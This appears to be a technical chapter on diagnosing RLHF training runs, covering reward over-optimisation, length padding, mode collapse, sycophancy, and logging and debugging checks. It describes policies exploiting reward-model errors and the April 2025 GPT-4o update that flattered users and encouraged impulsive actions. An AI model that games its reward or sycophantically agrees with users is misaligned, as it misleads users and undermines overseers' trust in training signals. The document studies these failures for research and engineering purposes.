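A training run can finish without numerical errors and still produce a model that people like less than the one it started from. The model may give answers that are garbled, padded or nearly identical across samples of the same prompt, or it may agree with users too readily. Each of these problems can come from the reward, the loop's settings or both, and the fix depends on the cause.

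### Over-optimisation

Measuring over-optimisation properly would require people to judge many checkpoints of many runs. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model instead of people. They treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and called them the gold reward. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained the policies only against the proxies, so the gold score could measure the policies' true quality.

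They optimised in two ways, with PPO and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the untrained policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score R followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d · (a − b · d)

PPO: R = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. Each gold-score curve rises and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. For PPO with the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gold score peaks at 1.79 when the KL divergence is 20, then falls to 1.03 at a divergence of 85 and to zero at about 148. Gao and colleagues chose the formulas by trying several, so a good fit alone would be weak evidence for them. But they settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

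Policies trained against larger proxy reward models reached higher gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Going over the same comparisons four times didn't help, but using four times as much data did. The policy's size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

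In Gao and colleagues' experiments, changing the KL penalty coefficient β did not change the gold score at a given divergence from the initial policy, although penalised runs had higher proxy scores. A larger β made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, which they compare to stopping the run early. If this holds generally, β can keep a run from going past the peak gold score but can't raise that peak. They tested the penalty with one policy size and one reward-model size, mostly used default PPO settings, and warn that the result may be sensitive to those settings.

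*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that this result should be expected, because a policy kept close to the reference model is still maximising a wrong reward. Improving the reward model changes how strong a KL penalty the policy needs. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a policy trained against an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one. When the reward model was fine-tuned to be less prone to overrate unfamiliar responses, the policy did better without the penalty.

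The two failed 1-billion-parameter runs in the summarisation reproduction had divergences of about 50 and 85 and win rates below 20%, which fits the falling part of Gao and colleagues' curve. One output from these runs began "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". Summaries had at most 53 tokens, so a divergence of 85 means at least 1.6 nats per token. On average, the policy therefore made each token it sampled about five times as probable as the reference model did.

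The settings alone can't explain these failures, because Huang and colleagues used the same β and learning rate for every run and report over-optimisation only at the smallest size. The policy and the reward model increased in size together, so the reproduction doesn't show which one's size mattered. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that the reward model's did, and the 1-billion-parameter reward models also usually disagreed with GPT-3.5. Even at that size, only two of the four seeds failed. Each seed had its own supervised model and reward model, so the cause could be a worse reward model or chance variation during training.

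A higher learning rate can also cause over-optimisation. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes runs on Pythia models that replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus. The 6.9-billion-parameter model trained stably at a learning rate of 0.0000001 but over-optimised at 0.000001. The 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimised severely at divergences that caused no immediate collapse in the 1-billion and 6.9-billion models, so a divergence that is safe for one model may be unsafe for another in the same family.

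*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the gold-reward design with newer models. A 70-billion-parameter reward model labelled up to 300,000 pairs of responses, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The best gold score grew roughly as the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. With the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for growth as log M and 80.3% for growth as √M.

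Their theory puts the largest possible gain at

σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

where σ is the spread of the gold rewards, K is the allowed KL divergence, and p is the chance that a response in the comparison data is relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the useful divergence from 7.1 to 13.3 nats and the largest gain by only 37%. Collecting more comparisons therefore allows a little more optimisation, but far less than the extra labelling might suggest.

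These values aren't useful as a target for PPO, because Gao and colleagues found that PPO moves much further from the starting policy than best-of-n does for the same gain. Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted existing responses and didn't train any policies, so their experiments don't show whether the finding about the KL penalty holds for current models.

### When reward errors have heavy tails

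Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, describe a case where the KL penalty could fail completely. They write the reward as true quality plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the policy copies the reference model except that, with frequency 10/t, it gives a response whose error is at least t. The average reward rises by about 10 or more for any large t. The KL divergence this requires depends on how rare such responses are under the reference model:

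| Error t | Frequency | KL, heavy tail: chance of exceeding t is 1/t² | KL, light tail: chance of exceeding t is e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.001 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can get the extra reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference model. In the last row, it behaves normally in 9,999 out of 10,000 responses, so its average quality is about the same as the reference model's. With the light tail, the KL divergence stays near 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if error and quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's quality grows without limit as β shrinks.

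The tested reward models looked light-tailed. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat were roughly bell-shaped, with an average of 0.33. An adversarial search found a text that scored 2.24, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced this text 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and raise its average score by only about 0.02.

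The theorem shows only that a harmful policy exists, not that training would find it. The policy gradient learns from sampled responses, and a response this improbable would never appear in a batch. Any fixed upper limit on the score also removes the problem, so it can't arise when responses are graded right or wrong against an answer key or when scores are clipped.

This argument concerns policies that stay close to the reference model, whereas the 1-billion-parameter summarisation policies went wrong at very high divergences. Gao and colleagues point out that if the errors were independent of quality and bell-shaped, the gold score would never fall. It did fall, so at least one of those assumptions is wrong. Kwa and colleagues think independence probably fails in practice. Over-optimisation can therefore happen without heavy tails, so light tails don't make a reward model safe to optimise.

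If the tails were heavy, an adaptive β might make matters worse. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a policy held at a fixed divergence would trade real quality for more extreme errors. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that a penalty based on the Rényi divergence limits reward inflation for one class of heavy tails. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) argues that the shape of the tail varies by prompt, so a test that pools all prompts could miss those with heavy tails.

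### Longer answers

Length is one of the easiest things for a policy to change under a KL penalty. Suppose the reference model has a 2% chance of ending its response at each token, so its responses average 50 tokens. A policy that lowers this chance to 1% but otherwise writes like the reference model doubles the average length, while its KL divergence from the reference model is only about 0.31 nats per response. At β = 0.05, that subtracts 0.016 points from the reward. A KL penalty strong enough to prevent this change would also prevent almost every other change.

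Reward models often give longer responses higher scores before the loop starts. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) reports a strong correlation between the length of 4,000 responses from a supervised model and their scores from a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. No reinforcement learning had taken place, so the bias came from the reward model and its training data.

The share of the training gain that comes from longer responses varies widely. Stiennon and colleagues attribute about a third of their largest model's lead over its supervised counterpart to length. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) sorts responses into 20-token bands and compares reward-model scores before and after PPO within each band. On WebGPT, a set of questions with long answers, the gain within bands was 2% of the total, and the rest came from moving to longer responses. The within-band share was higher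 on a second dataset, probably because the supervised model's answers were already close to the length limit. PPO with a reward for length alone performed about as well as standard PPO.

The results of the summarisation reproduction are more favourable. When Huang and colleagues compared summaries of similar length relative to the human-written one, the PPO models beat the supervised models at every length. The two results are compatible because one is based on the reward model's score and the other on a separate judge's preference. The summaries were also limited to 53 tokens, which left little room for padding. PPO's win rate still rose with length, which may be due as much to the judge preferring longer summaries as to the summaries being better.

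Correcting for length doesn't prevent over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. As in Gao and colleagues' PPO runs, these methods' win rates rise and then fall as the policy moves away from the reference. A length correction changed the curve but didn't remove the decline, and may have made it worse. Small models and models held close to the reference relied more on length. This fits the calculation above, because a policy can still lengthen its answers with a small KL budget.

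Several loop settings also affect response length, including how the program averages the loss over tokens, whether it whitens rewards, and how it handles unfinished responses. Huang and colleagues tested reward whitening and found that it made the summaries shorter, so a loop setting can change length even when the preference data stay the same. Their test doesn't cover the other settings. Two runs with the same reward model, one averaging the loss per response and the other dividing by a constant, would show how much the averaging method affects length.

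### Loss of diversity

A trained model often gives much the same answer each time it gets the same prompt. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that this can happen even when every part of the loop works correctly, because the objective favours a narrow policy. That policy weights each response by its reference probability times e^(r/β).

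A small β magnifies differences in score. At β = 0.001, a lead of only 0.01 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response over the lower-scoring one by about 22,000. With a learned reward model, a lead that small is probably noise, so the policy may settle on one answer because of noise alone.

When two responses get the same score, the ratio of their probabilities is the same in the optimal policy as in the reference model. Suppose the reference model solves a problem by one method 20% of the time and by another 0.2% of the time, and both give the right answer. The optimal policy uses the first method 100 times as often as the second at every value of β.

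*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It proves that the optimal policy can't collapse completely, because it gives every response some probability, provided the reference model does. Both arguments are correct, but the guarantee has little practical value because, at odds of 22,000 to 1, a group of 16 responses will almost never contain the less favoured one.

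Reversing the KL divergence, as k3 in the loss does, helps only somewhat. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives that if the best strategy outscores the others by at least Δ and had probability p under the reference model, the others together keep at most β(1 − p)/Δ of the probability. With β = 0.01, Δ = 0.5 and p = 0.2, that is 1.6%. When strategies score equally, the reversed penalty also keeps them in the reference model's proportions.

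GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the reward instead. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), picks a good response z that the reference model finds probable and raises the reward of other good responses y until the optimal policy would give them the same probability. From the formula for the optimum, the new reward has to be

r′(y) = r(z) + β · [ log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) ]

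For the two methods in the example, the bonus for the rare one is 0.46 at β = 0.1. Subtracting the usual KL penalty from r′(y) cancels the reference probability of y and leaves

r(z) + β · log π_ref(z) − β · log π_θ(y)

Among good responses, the policy therefore gets a higher reward for those it currently produces rarely. Bad responses keep the ordinary penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues report that this increased diversity without lowering quality, both in language models, on tasks with and without checkable answers, and in a model that designs molecules. The bonus could reward length, because longer responses usually have lower probabilities under the reference model. At β = 0.1, a response whose reference log-probability is 100 lower would gain 10 points.

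*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the training process rather than to the optimum. It analyses a simplified model with an answer key and no KL or entropy term. If P is the total probability of a right answer, the policy gradient raises the logit of each correct method in proportion to that method's probability times 1 − P. If two correct methods have probabilities of 20% and 10%, the first method's logit rises twice as much as the second's, so its lead grows with each update. In the idealised limit, the method that starts ahead ends up with all the probability, even though both earn the same reward. The analysis treats methods as independent, but in a real network a change to one also affects the others.

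*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the collapse to maximising expected reward, while the KL penalty only counteracts it. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* adds that a network may not be able to represent the ideal distribution. When it can't and β is small, any gain in the success rate outweighs staying close to the reference model, which favours narrow policies.

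The two explanations predict different effects of β. If training reaches the regularised optimum, correct methods keep the proportions they had relative to each other under the reference model. If the training dynamics dominate, the common method becomes more frequent relative to the rare one throughout the run. Counting how often each method appears among correct answers at several checkpoints, with and without a KL penalty, would help distinguish the two explanations.

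In mathematics and code, lost diversity becomes visible when the model gets several attempts at each problem. Suppose one policy has a 30% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. The second solves more problems on a single attempt (50% against 30%), but with 16 attempts per problem, the first solves 99.7% and the second still solves 50%. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe better single-attempt results and worse multi-attempt results as frequent in training with verifiable rewards, and they propose replacing the standard KL divergence.

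Preserving more variety can also reduce accuracy. In a mathematics run with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* found that the ordinary KL penalty worked better than the reversed one, probably because the latter kept entropy higher than was useful. Some loss of diversity may be acceptable in a model that will answer each question once. It matters more when users ask for several ideas, or when a later training run starts from this model and needs to explore.

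### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user's view even when it is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, separate the role of the reward from that of the optimisation. Let p be the share of the reference model's responses that agree with a false claim. For the optimal policy, this share changes by

p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

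where m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over the agreeing responses, m₀ is the average over the others, and Z is the average over all of them. Agreement increases if m₁ is larger than m₀. If the reference model almost never agrees with false claims, p(1 − p) is near zero and moderate optimisation changes little.

The table gives the share of agreeing responses after optimisation for two invented reward models, starting from 20%. In the first, every agreeing response scores 0.5 more than every correction. In the second, corrections always score 0.5, while agreeing responses score 0 except for 1% of them, which score 5:

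| Reward model | β = 5 | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement always scores higher | 22% | 29% | 97% |
| Agreement usually scores lower | 19% | 27% | almost 100% |

With the first reward model, the reward determines which way the policy moves and β determines how far. With the second, corrections score higher on average, but agreement still increases at the two lower values of β because a few agreeing responses score very high and dominate the exponential average. A reward model that favours honest corrections on average can therefore still produce a sycophantic policy if the KL penalty is weak.

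Shapira and colleagues trace the initial bias to labellers' comparisons. If labellers favour answers that share the user's view, the reward model learns to score those answers higher. In their experiments, such reward gaps were common, and the policies' behaviour shifted in every configuration they considered. They note that earlier evidence of sycophancy after RLHF is mostly observational and doesn't separate the effect of the learned reward from that of the algorithm.

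The best-known case is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes a model update's sycophancy partly to the mix of rewards. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

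Changes to the reward that pass separate tests can still fail together. Suppose the primary reward scores an answer that agrees with the user 0.5 lower than an honest one, and each of three new signals scores it 0.2 higher. The agreeing answer is still 0.3 behind with one new signal and 0.1 behind with two, but with all three it is 0.1 ahead, and training starts to favour it. The weights used to add these scores are loop settings, although the bias in each signal comes from its data.

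OpenAI did not catch the problem in its tests before release. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Those user tests relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward used, so they were likely to share its bias. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the model.

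The account is an early assessment by the company responsible. It gives no results from a run without the ratings reward, and it doesn't state the weights or the value of β, so it doesn't show how much of the change came from the ratings, the other updates or the strength of the optimisation. Separating these effects would require runs that vary the mix at a fixed β, and others that vary β with the same mix.

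Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward. They derive the correction that keeps the policy as close as possible to the ordinary RLHF policy without letting sycophancy rise above the reference model's level. To apply it, the program has to detect which prompts contain a false claim and whether a response endorses that claim. Detection errors would train the policy to contradict users who are right.

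## Checking a run and finding what went wrong

Padding and sycophancy appear only in the trained model's answers, but a small batch is enough to reveal many faults in the loop itself before the first full update.

### Before training

The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so every response token should initially have a log-ratio of zero, apart from rounding. Checking individual tokens is better than checking the average, where positive and negative errors can cancel. If the log-ratios aren't zero, the program may have loaded two different checkpoints, divided only one model's logits by the temperature, or left dropout on.

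On the first optimizer step, every importance ratio should be 1, unless the program takes the old log-probabilities from the generation software. Even tiny errors are suspicious if they all have the same sign. *Common Pitfalls*, in the documentation for the image-generator training library verl-omni, describes an average ratio of 0.99996 before any update. The program had computed log-probabilities from 32-bit samples but stored the samples in 16 bits, so recomputing the log-probabilities gave different values. In text training, stored log-probabilities can still lose precision this way, although the tokens can't.

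The mask should contain a 1 for each response token, including EOS tokens, for a total of 12 in the worked example. Decoding the tokens where the mask is 1 will show whether any of the prompt was included. Adding ten padding tokens to every sequence should leave the loss unchanged, apart from rounding.

When the loop's own code does the scoring, the reward model should prefer clearly good answers to clearly bad ones. Huang and colleagues tested 6.9-billion-parameter reward models on pairs of summaries labelled from 1 to 9. The models agreed with people on 80% of pairs labelled 1, 77% of those labelled 9, and only 58% to 59% of those labelled 4 or 6. The researchers took the labels as confidence ratings and found the high accuracy at 1 surprising. But 1 and 9 probably both mark strong preferences, for opposite summaries, because accuracy falls from both ends towards the middle and there are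 no results for a label of 5. A reward model with 69% accuracy overall should therefore get nearly 80% of clear comparisons right. Accuracy near 50% on those comparisons suggests a fault in the scoring code.

The last check is whether the loop can learn a trivial reward. *PPO Trainer*, a page in Hugging Face's documentation for the TRL training library, gives a command that trains a 1-billion-parameter model on 10,000 responses with a dummy reward model. This shows that the program runs, but not that the model learns the rewarded behaviour. A better test gives a score of 1 to responses under some length and 0 to the rest, with the cutoff set so that the starting policy meets it about half the time. The average score should soon rise, and reversing the scores should make the responses longer. If they get shorter both times, something other than the reward is changing their length. Random scores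 should produce no steady trend in entropy or length. If a trend appears, the sampler and the trainer may be using different distributions.

### What to log during training

| Quantity | How to compute it | Warning pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Average before the KL penalty | Falls suddenly, or rises while an outside judge's preference falls |
| KL from the reference model | Sum of a response's log-ratios, averaged over responses | Stays negative, or rises sharply |
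| Penalised reward | Score minus β times the KL | Stops rising or falls |
| Entropy | Average entropy of the next-token distributions | Changes quickly in either direction |
| Response length | Average number of response tokens | Jumps, or grows without better answers |
| Unfinished responses | Share that reach the limit without an EOS token | Rises |
| Equal-score groups | Share of prompts whose responses all score the same | Rises towards 1 |
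| Clipped fraction | Share of tokens for which clipping removes the gradient | Stays high |
| Gradient norm | Length of the gradient before gradient clipping | Spikes or climbs steadily |
| Explained variance | 1 − (variance of the value model's errors / variance of its targets) | Stays near zero or below |
| Log-probability gap | Trainer's log-probability of each sampled token minus the generator's | Average or largest gap grows |

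Programs use similar names for different quantities. TRL logs two entropies, and one of them is the sum of the negative log-probabilities over the whole response. At 0.5 nats per token, this sum rises from 25 to 50 nats when responses grow from 50 to 100 tokens, even though the policy is no less certain about each token.

Score, entropy, length, unfinished responses and gradient norm have no general thresholds because their normal values depend on the task, so comparing them with earlier steps of the same run is more useful. For explained variance, RLinf's *Training Metrics* says only that values closer to 1 are better. An explained variance of 0 means the value model predicts no better than a constant.

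Hugging Face advises keeping KL from the reference model positive and not too large, but gives no upper limit. A single batch can have a negative average by chance, but many in a row suggest a fault in generation. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* gives the example of a minimum response length, which makes the generator ignore the EOS token until the response is long enough. Suppose the policy learns to give that blocked token a probability of 0.9. The other tokens then share the remaining 0.1, so each sampled token has a log-ratio of about −2.3 if the reference model rarely predicts EOS there. At β = 0.1, the KL term adds about 0.23 to the reward for each token, even if the response is no better.

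verl-omni's *Training Metrics* treats a share of equal-score groups that stays above 0.5 as a sign that the task is too easy or too hard. The advice is for image models, and the right limit depends on the group size G. If every problem had the same pass rate, half the groups would have equal scores at a pass rate of about 8% with G = 8 and about 1% with G = 64. The same page says a falling spread of scores usually gives an earlier warning. The program should compute this spread within each group and then average across groups, as Swift, another training library, does. If one prompt's responses all score 0 and another's all score 1, the pooled standard deviation is 0.5, although neither group has any spread.

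The published range for the clipped fraction has little support. A walkinglabs course gives 5% to 15% as normal and persistent values above 30% as too high, but those figures are for a toy control task. Huang and colleagues recorded clipping on only 0.46% of tokens in OpenAI's successful style-writing run.

Hugging Face also advises keeping the average importance ratio near 1.0 and considers 2.0 or 0.1 far too extreme. But the average can hide outliers. In the same recordings, PyTorch's version of Adam gave an average ratio of 1.011 and a maximum of 1.81. Microsoft (2026) reports a similar pattern in small experiments with a tool-using model, where extreme values grew while the averages stayed stable. Logs should therefore include the largest and smallest values, or at least the 1st and 99th percentiles.

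### Thresholds for the log-probability gap

The most detailed published thresholds are for the gap between the generation and training software. NVIDIA's *An in-depth Walkthrough of GRPO in NeMo RL* recommends averaging e^|gap| over the sampled tokens, which gives 1 when the programs agree. If the gap is 1 for 1% of tokens and 0 for the rest, the average is 1.017. NVIDIA says a steep rise past 1.01 to 1.02 usually means a problem with how the weights are being updated, while a very spiky curve can mean a bug in the generator or in copying weights to it.

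NVIDIA also considers a KL divergence below 0.001 between the two programs acceptable. Thinking Machines' *RL Hyperparameters*, the guide to a commercial training service, reports stable training below 0.01. The limits may differ partly because Thinking Machines compares the sampler with the current policy, which may have changed since the responses were generated. Neither page gives experiments for its limit, and NVIDIA notes that a typical mismatch is already about 0.001, so the trend is more informative than a single reading above the limit.

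The direction of the divergence also matters. NVIDIA describes a token with a log-probability of about −5 in the generator and −15 in the trainer. Under the k3 estimator, this token contributes about 9 to the divergence from the generator to the trainer, and about 22,000 in the reverse direction. Averaged with 4,999 tokens that match, the divergence is 0.002 in the first direction and 4.4 in the second.

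If the run corrects for the gap with importance weights v, the effective sample size shows how many samples still matter:

ESS = (average of v)² / average of v²

The effective sample size, as a fraction of the number of samples, is 1 when all importance weights are equal. With nine weights of 1 and one of 10, it is 0.33, and capping the large weight at 2 raises it to 0.93. nano-verl's *Rollout Importance Sampling* recommends keeping it above 0.5 and warns about values below 0.3. A run can track the mismatch between training and inference without correcting for it. Swift's *training inference mismatch* gives the setting for this as `--log_rollout_offpolicy_metrics true`.

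### From symptom to cause

| Symptom | Likely causes | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Score never rises | Fault in the update, or a task with too little signal | Train on the trivial reward. If the policy learns it, the update works. |
| KL stays negative | Blocked or truncated tokens, or a wrong mask | Sample without restrictions. If the KL is still negative, inspect the mask. |
| Score rises but penalised reward falls | Rising β, or drift that earns too little | Recompute the penalised reward from the logs with β held fixed. |
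| Score rises but a judge's preference falls | Over-optimisation, or bias in the judge | Ask people to compare two checkpoints without knowing which is which. |
| Many groups have equal scores | Easy prompts, impossible prompts, or lost variety | Count right and wrong groups separately, then read several responses to one prompt. |
| Responses suddenly get longer | Rewarded padding, useful reasoning, or failure to stop | Rescore answers with the filler removed, and read the unfinished ones. |
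| Gradient norm spikes | One unusual batch, or an unstable policy | Replay the batch on an earlier checkpoint, with separate norms for the policy and value model. |
| Score collapses | Failed weight transfer, numerical mismatch, or a bad batch | Restart from a checkpoint and change one thing at a time. |

These tests require data saved during the run. Each checkpoint needs the optimizer state as well as the weights, and the program should save some complete batches with their tokens, scores and both sets of log-probabilities.

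### A rising score and a falling preference

The numbers in this example are invented. A summarisation run uses a learned reward model with β = 0.05. At each checkpoint, a separate judge compares 500 summaries with human-written ones:

| Step | Score | KL | Penalised reward | Judge prefers the policy | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.0 | 6 | 0.70 | 45% | 30 |
| 600 | 2.3 | 15 | 1.55 | 58% | 36 |
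| 1,000 | 3.6 | 32 | 2.00 | 51% | 38 |
| 1,400 | 5.2 | 58 | 2.30 | 30% | 39 |

The penalised reward rises throughout the run, so it passes Hugging Face's test. With 500 comparisons, the judge's percentages have a standard error of about 2 points, so chance can't explain the fall from 58% to 30%.

Length is an unlikely cause, because the average summary grew by only three tokens after step 600. A fall in preference within every length band would confirm this. To test the judge, people compare 100 pairs of summaries from steps 600 and 1,400 without knowing which is which. They choose the earlier one 74 times, so the policy really has got worse.

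A second reward model, trained on different comparisons, then rescores both sets of summaries. If its average score falls, the policy has exploited errors specific to the first model. If the score rises too, both models probably share a bias, and averaging their scores wouldn't help. In either case, the practical response is to go back to step 600, collect human comparisons of the later summaries, and retrain the reward model before continuing. The judge should also assess the step-600 checkpoint on new prompts, because choosing it as the best of several checkpoints biases its 58% slightly upward.

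### A sudden collapse

The numbers here are also invented. A mixture-of-experts model trains on mathematics problems with an answer key, and the program recomputes the old log-probabilities in the trainer:

| Step | Accuracy | KL between generator and trainer | Largest token gap | KL from the old policy | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52% | 0.0007 | 0.9 | 0.0004 | 0.2 |
| 250 | 61% | 0.0015 | 2.5 | 0.0004 | 0.2 |
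| 300 | 60% | 0.006 | 6 | 0.0005 | 0.3 |
| 320 | 31% | 0.04 | 11 | 0.002 | 4.1 |

The gap between the two programs grew well before accuracy fell, while the KL from the old policy and the gradient norm gave almost no warning. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* similarly reports that the gradient norm in its GRPO run with recomputation spiked only after the reward had started to fall. In its run with bypass, the reward fell without a comparable spike in the loss. An alarm on the loss or gradient norm may therefore come too late or not at all.

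A failed weight transfer would produce a similar growing gap, so the gap alone doesn't prove that rounding caused the collapse. Loading the step-300 checkpoint from disk into both programs and scoring the same saved responses tests for this. If the gap disappeared, the transfer would be at fault. Here it stays at 0.006, so the programs score the responses differently even with identical weights.

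Next, restart the run from step 250 in three versions:

- With nothing changed, it collapses at step 330.
- With the prompts in a different order, it collapses at step 345.
- With a generator that matches the trainer exactly, it is still improving at step 600.

The unchanged version is needed because restarting alone can sometimes prevent a collapse. The reordered version rules out a single bad batch as the cause, and the last version shows that removing the mismatch prevents the collapse. Another restart at a tenth of the learning rate would show whether smaller updates also prevent it.

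### Evaluating the trained model

The final evaluation needs held-out prompts and a judge other than the reward model, since the policy was trained to raise the reward model's score. Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the judge and randomised the order of the two summaries, because language-model judges can favour a response for its position. People should also judge a sample of the pairs, to show how far the automatic judge can be trusted.

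The comparison should also control for response length relative to the reference answer. If a new model has a higher win rate than the old one overall, but not among responses of similar length, the improvement comes from length.

When only the final checkpoints are compared, a method can look better just because its policy moved further from the reference model. Suppose a run with β = 0.05 ends at a KL divergence of 20 nats with a 65% win rate, and another with β = 0.1 ends at 10 nats with 60%. If the first run also had a 60% win rate when it passed 10 nats, the larger β only limited how far the policy moved. Plotting win rate against KL for all saved checkpoints shows whether this happened. The KL values must come from the same reference model, prompts, temperature and estimator.

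### Variation across seeds and libraries

In the summarisation reproduction, two of the four 1-billion-parameter policies failed. At that failure rate, a single run would look fine 50% of the time, but four runs would all look fine only 6% of the time. Validation accuracy, the usual check on a reward model, wouldn't have identified the bad seeds, because its standard deviation across the four reward models was only 0.2 points. The reward models' average scores varied much more, with standard deviations across seeds of 0.9 to 2.4 points depending on model size, so raw scores aren't comparable between seeds.

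The cost of a training run discourages people from repeating it. When Huang and colleagues tried to run the 2019 summarisation task, each run took almost four days on a machine that rented for about $31 an hour, or roughly $3,000 in total. They found the training brittle. The reward went up, but they couldn't reproduce the copying behaviour that OpenAI had reported, so a run can match the original's reward curve without matching its behaviour.

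A reimplementation that matched many details of OpenAI's original code produced nearly identical learning curves on the style-writing tasks. TensorFlow and PyTorch compute variance differently by default, which changed one whitened reward from 0.05 to 0.14 in a test with nine numbers, but the effect practically disappears over thousands of tokens. The difference between the two libraries' versions of Adam had a much larger effect.

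Libraries also differ in how they treat unfinished responses. The summarisation reproduction replaces their score with −1, whereas TRL subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward model's score. In the worked example, subtracting a penalty of 1 would give response D a score of 0.5 instead of −1.0 and move it from last place to third. NVIDIA's library can leave unfinished responses out of the loss but still counts them in the group's baseline.

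Hugging Face tested TRL with a 1-billion-parameter supervised model and reward model from the reproduction. GPT-4o mini preferred the trained policy's summaries 64.7% of the time, compared with 33.0% for the supervised model. A second implementation can therefore succeed at the size where two of the original runs failed. This result doesn't measure the effect of the library, because the judge was different and Hugging Face reports only one run. Measuring that effect would take several seeds in each library, with the same starting models, settings and judge.

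### What a report has to state

An outsider can't assess a run from the algorithm's name and a reward curve. The table lists what a report should include, with the summarisation reproduction as an example:

| Item | What to state | Summarisation reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Batch | Prompts, responses per prompt, minibatches and passes | 512, 1, 1 and 4 |
| Sampling | Temperature, truncation and length limit, and whether the trainer uses the same distribution | Temperature 0.7, 53 tokens |
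| Unfinished responses | New score, subtracted penalty or mask, and whether they count in the baseline | Score replaced with −1 |
| KL penalty | Estimator, placement in the reward or loss, β, and the spread of the scores | k1 in the reward, β = 0.05, average spread 1.4 to 1.9 |
| Baseline | Value model and λ, or group size, and any rescaling | Value model, λ = 0.95, whitened advantages |
| Loss averaging | Per response, per token or by a constant | Missing from the settings table, but the code is public |
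| Lag | Updates between generation and training, and any correction for mismatch | Missing from the settings table, but the code is public |
| Evaluation | Judge, length control, number of seeds and failed runs | GPT-3.5, length-controlled, four seeds per size, failures included |
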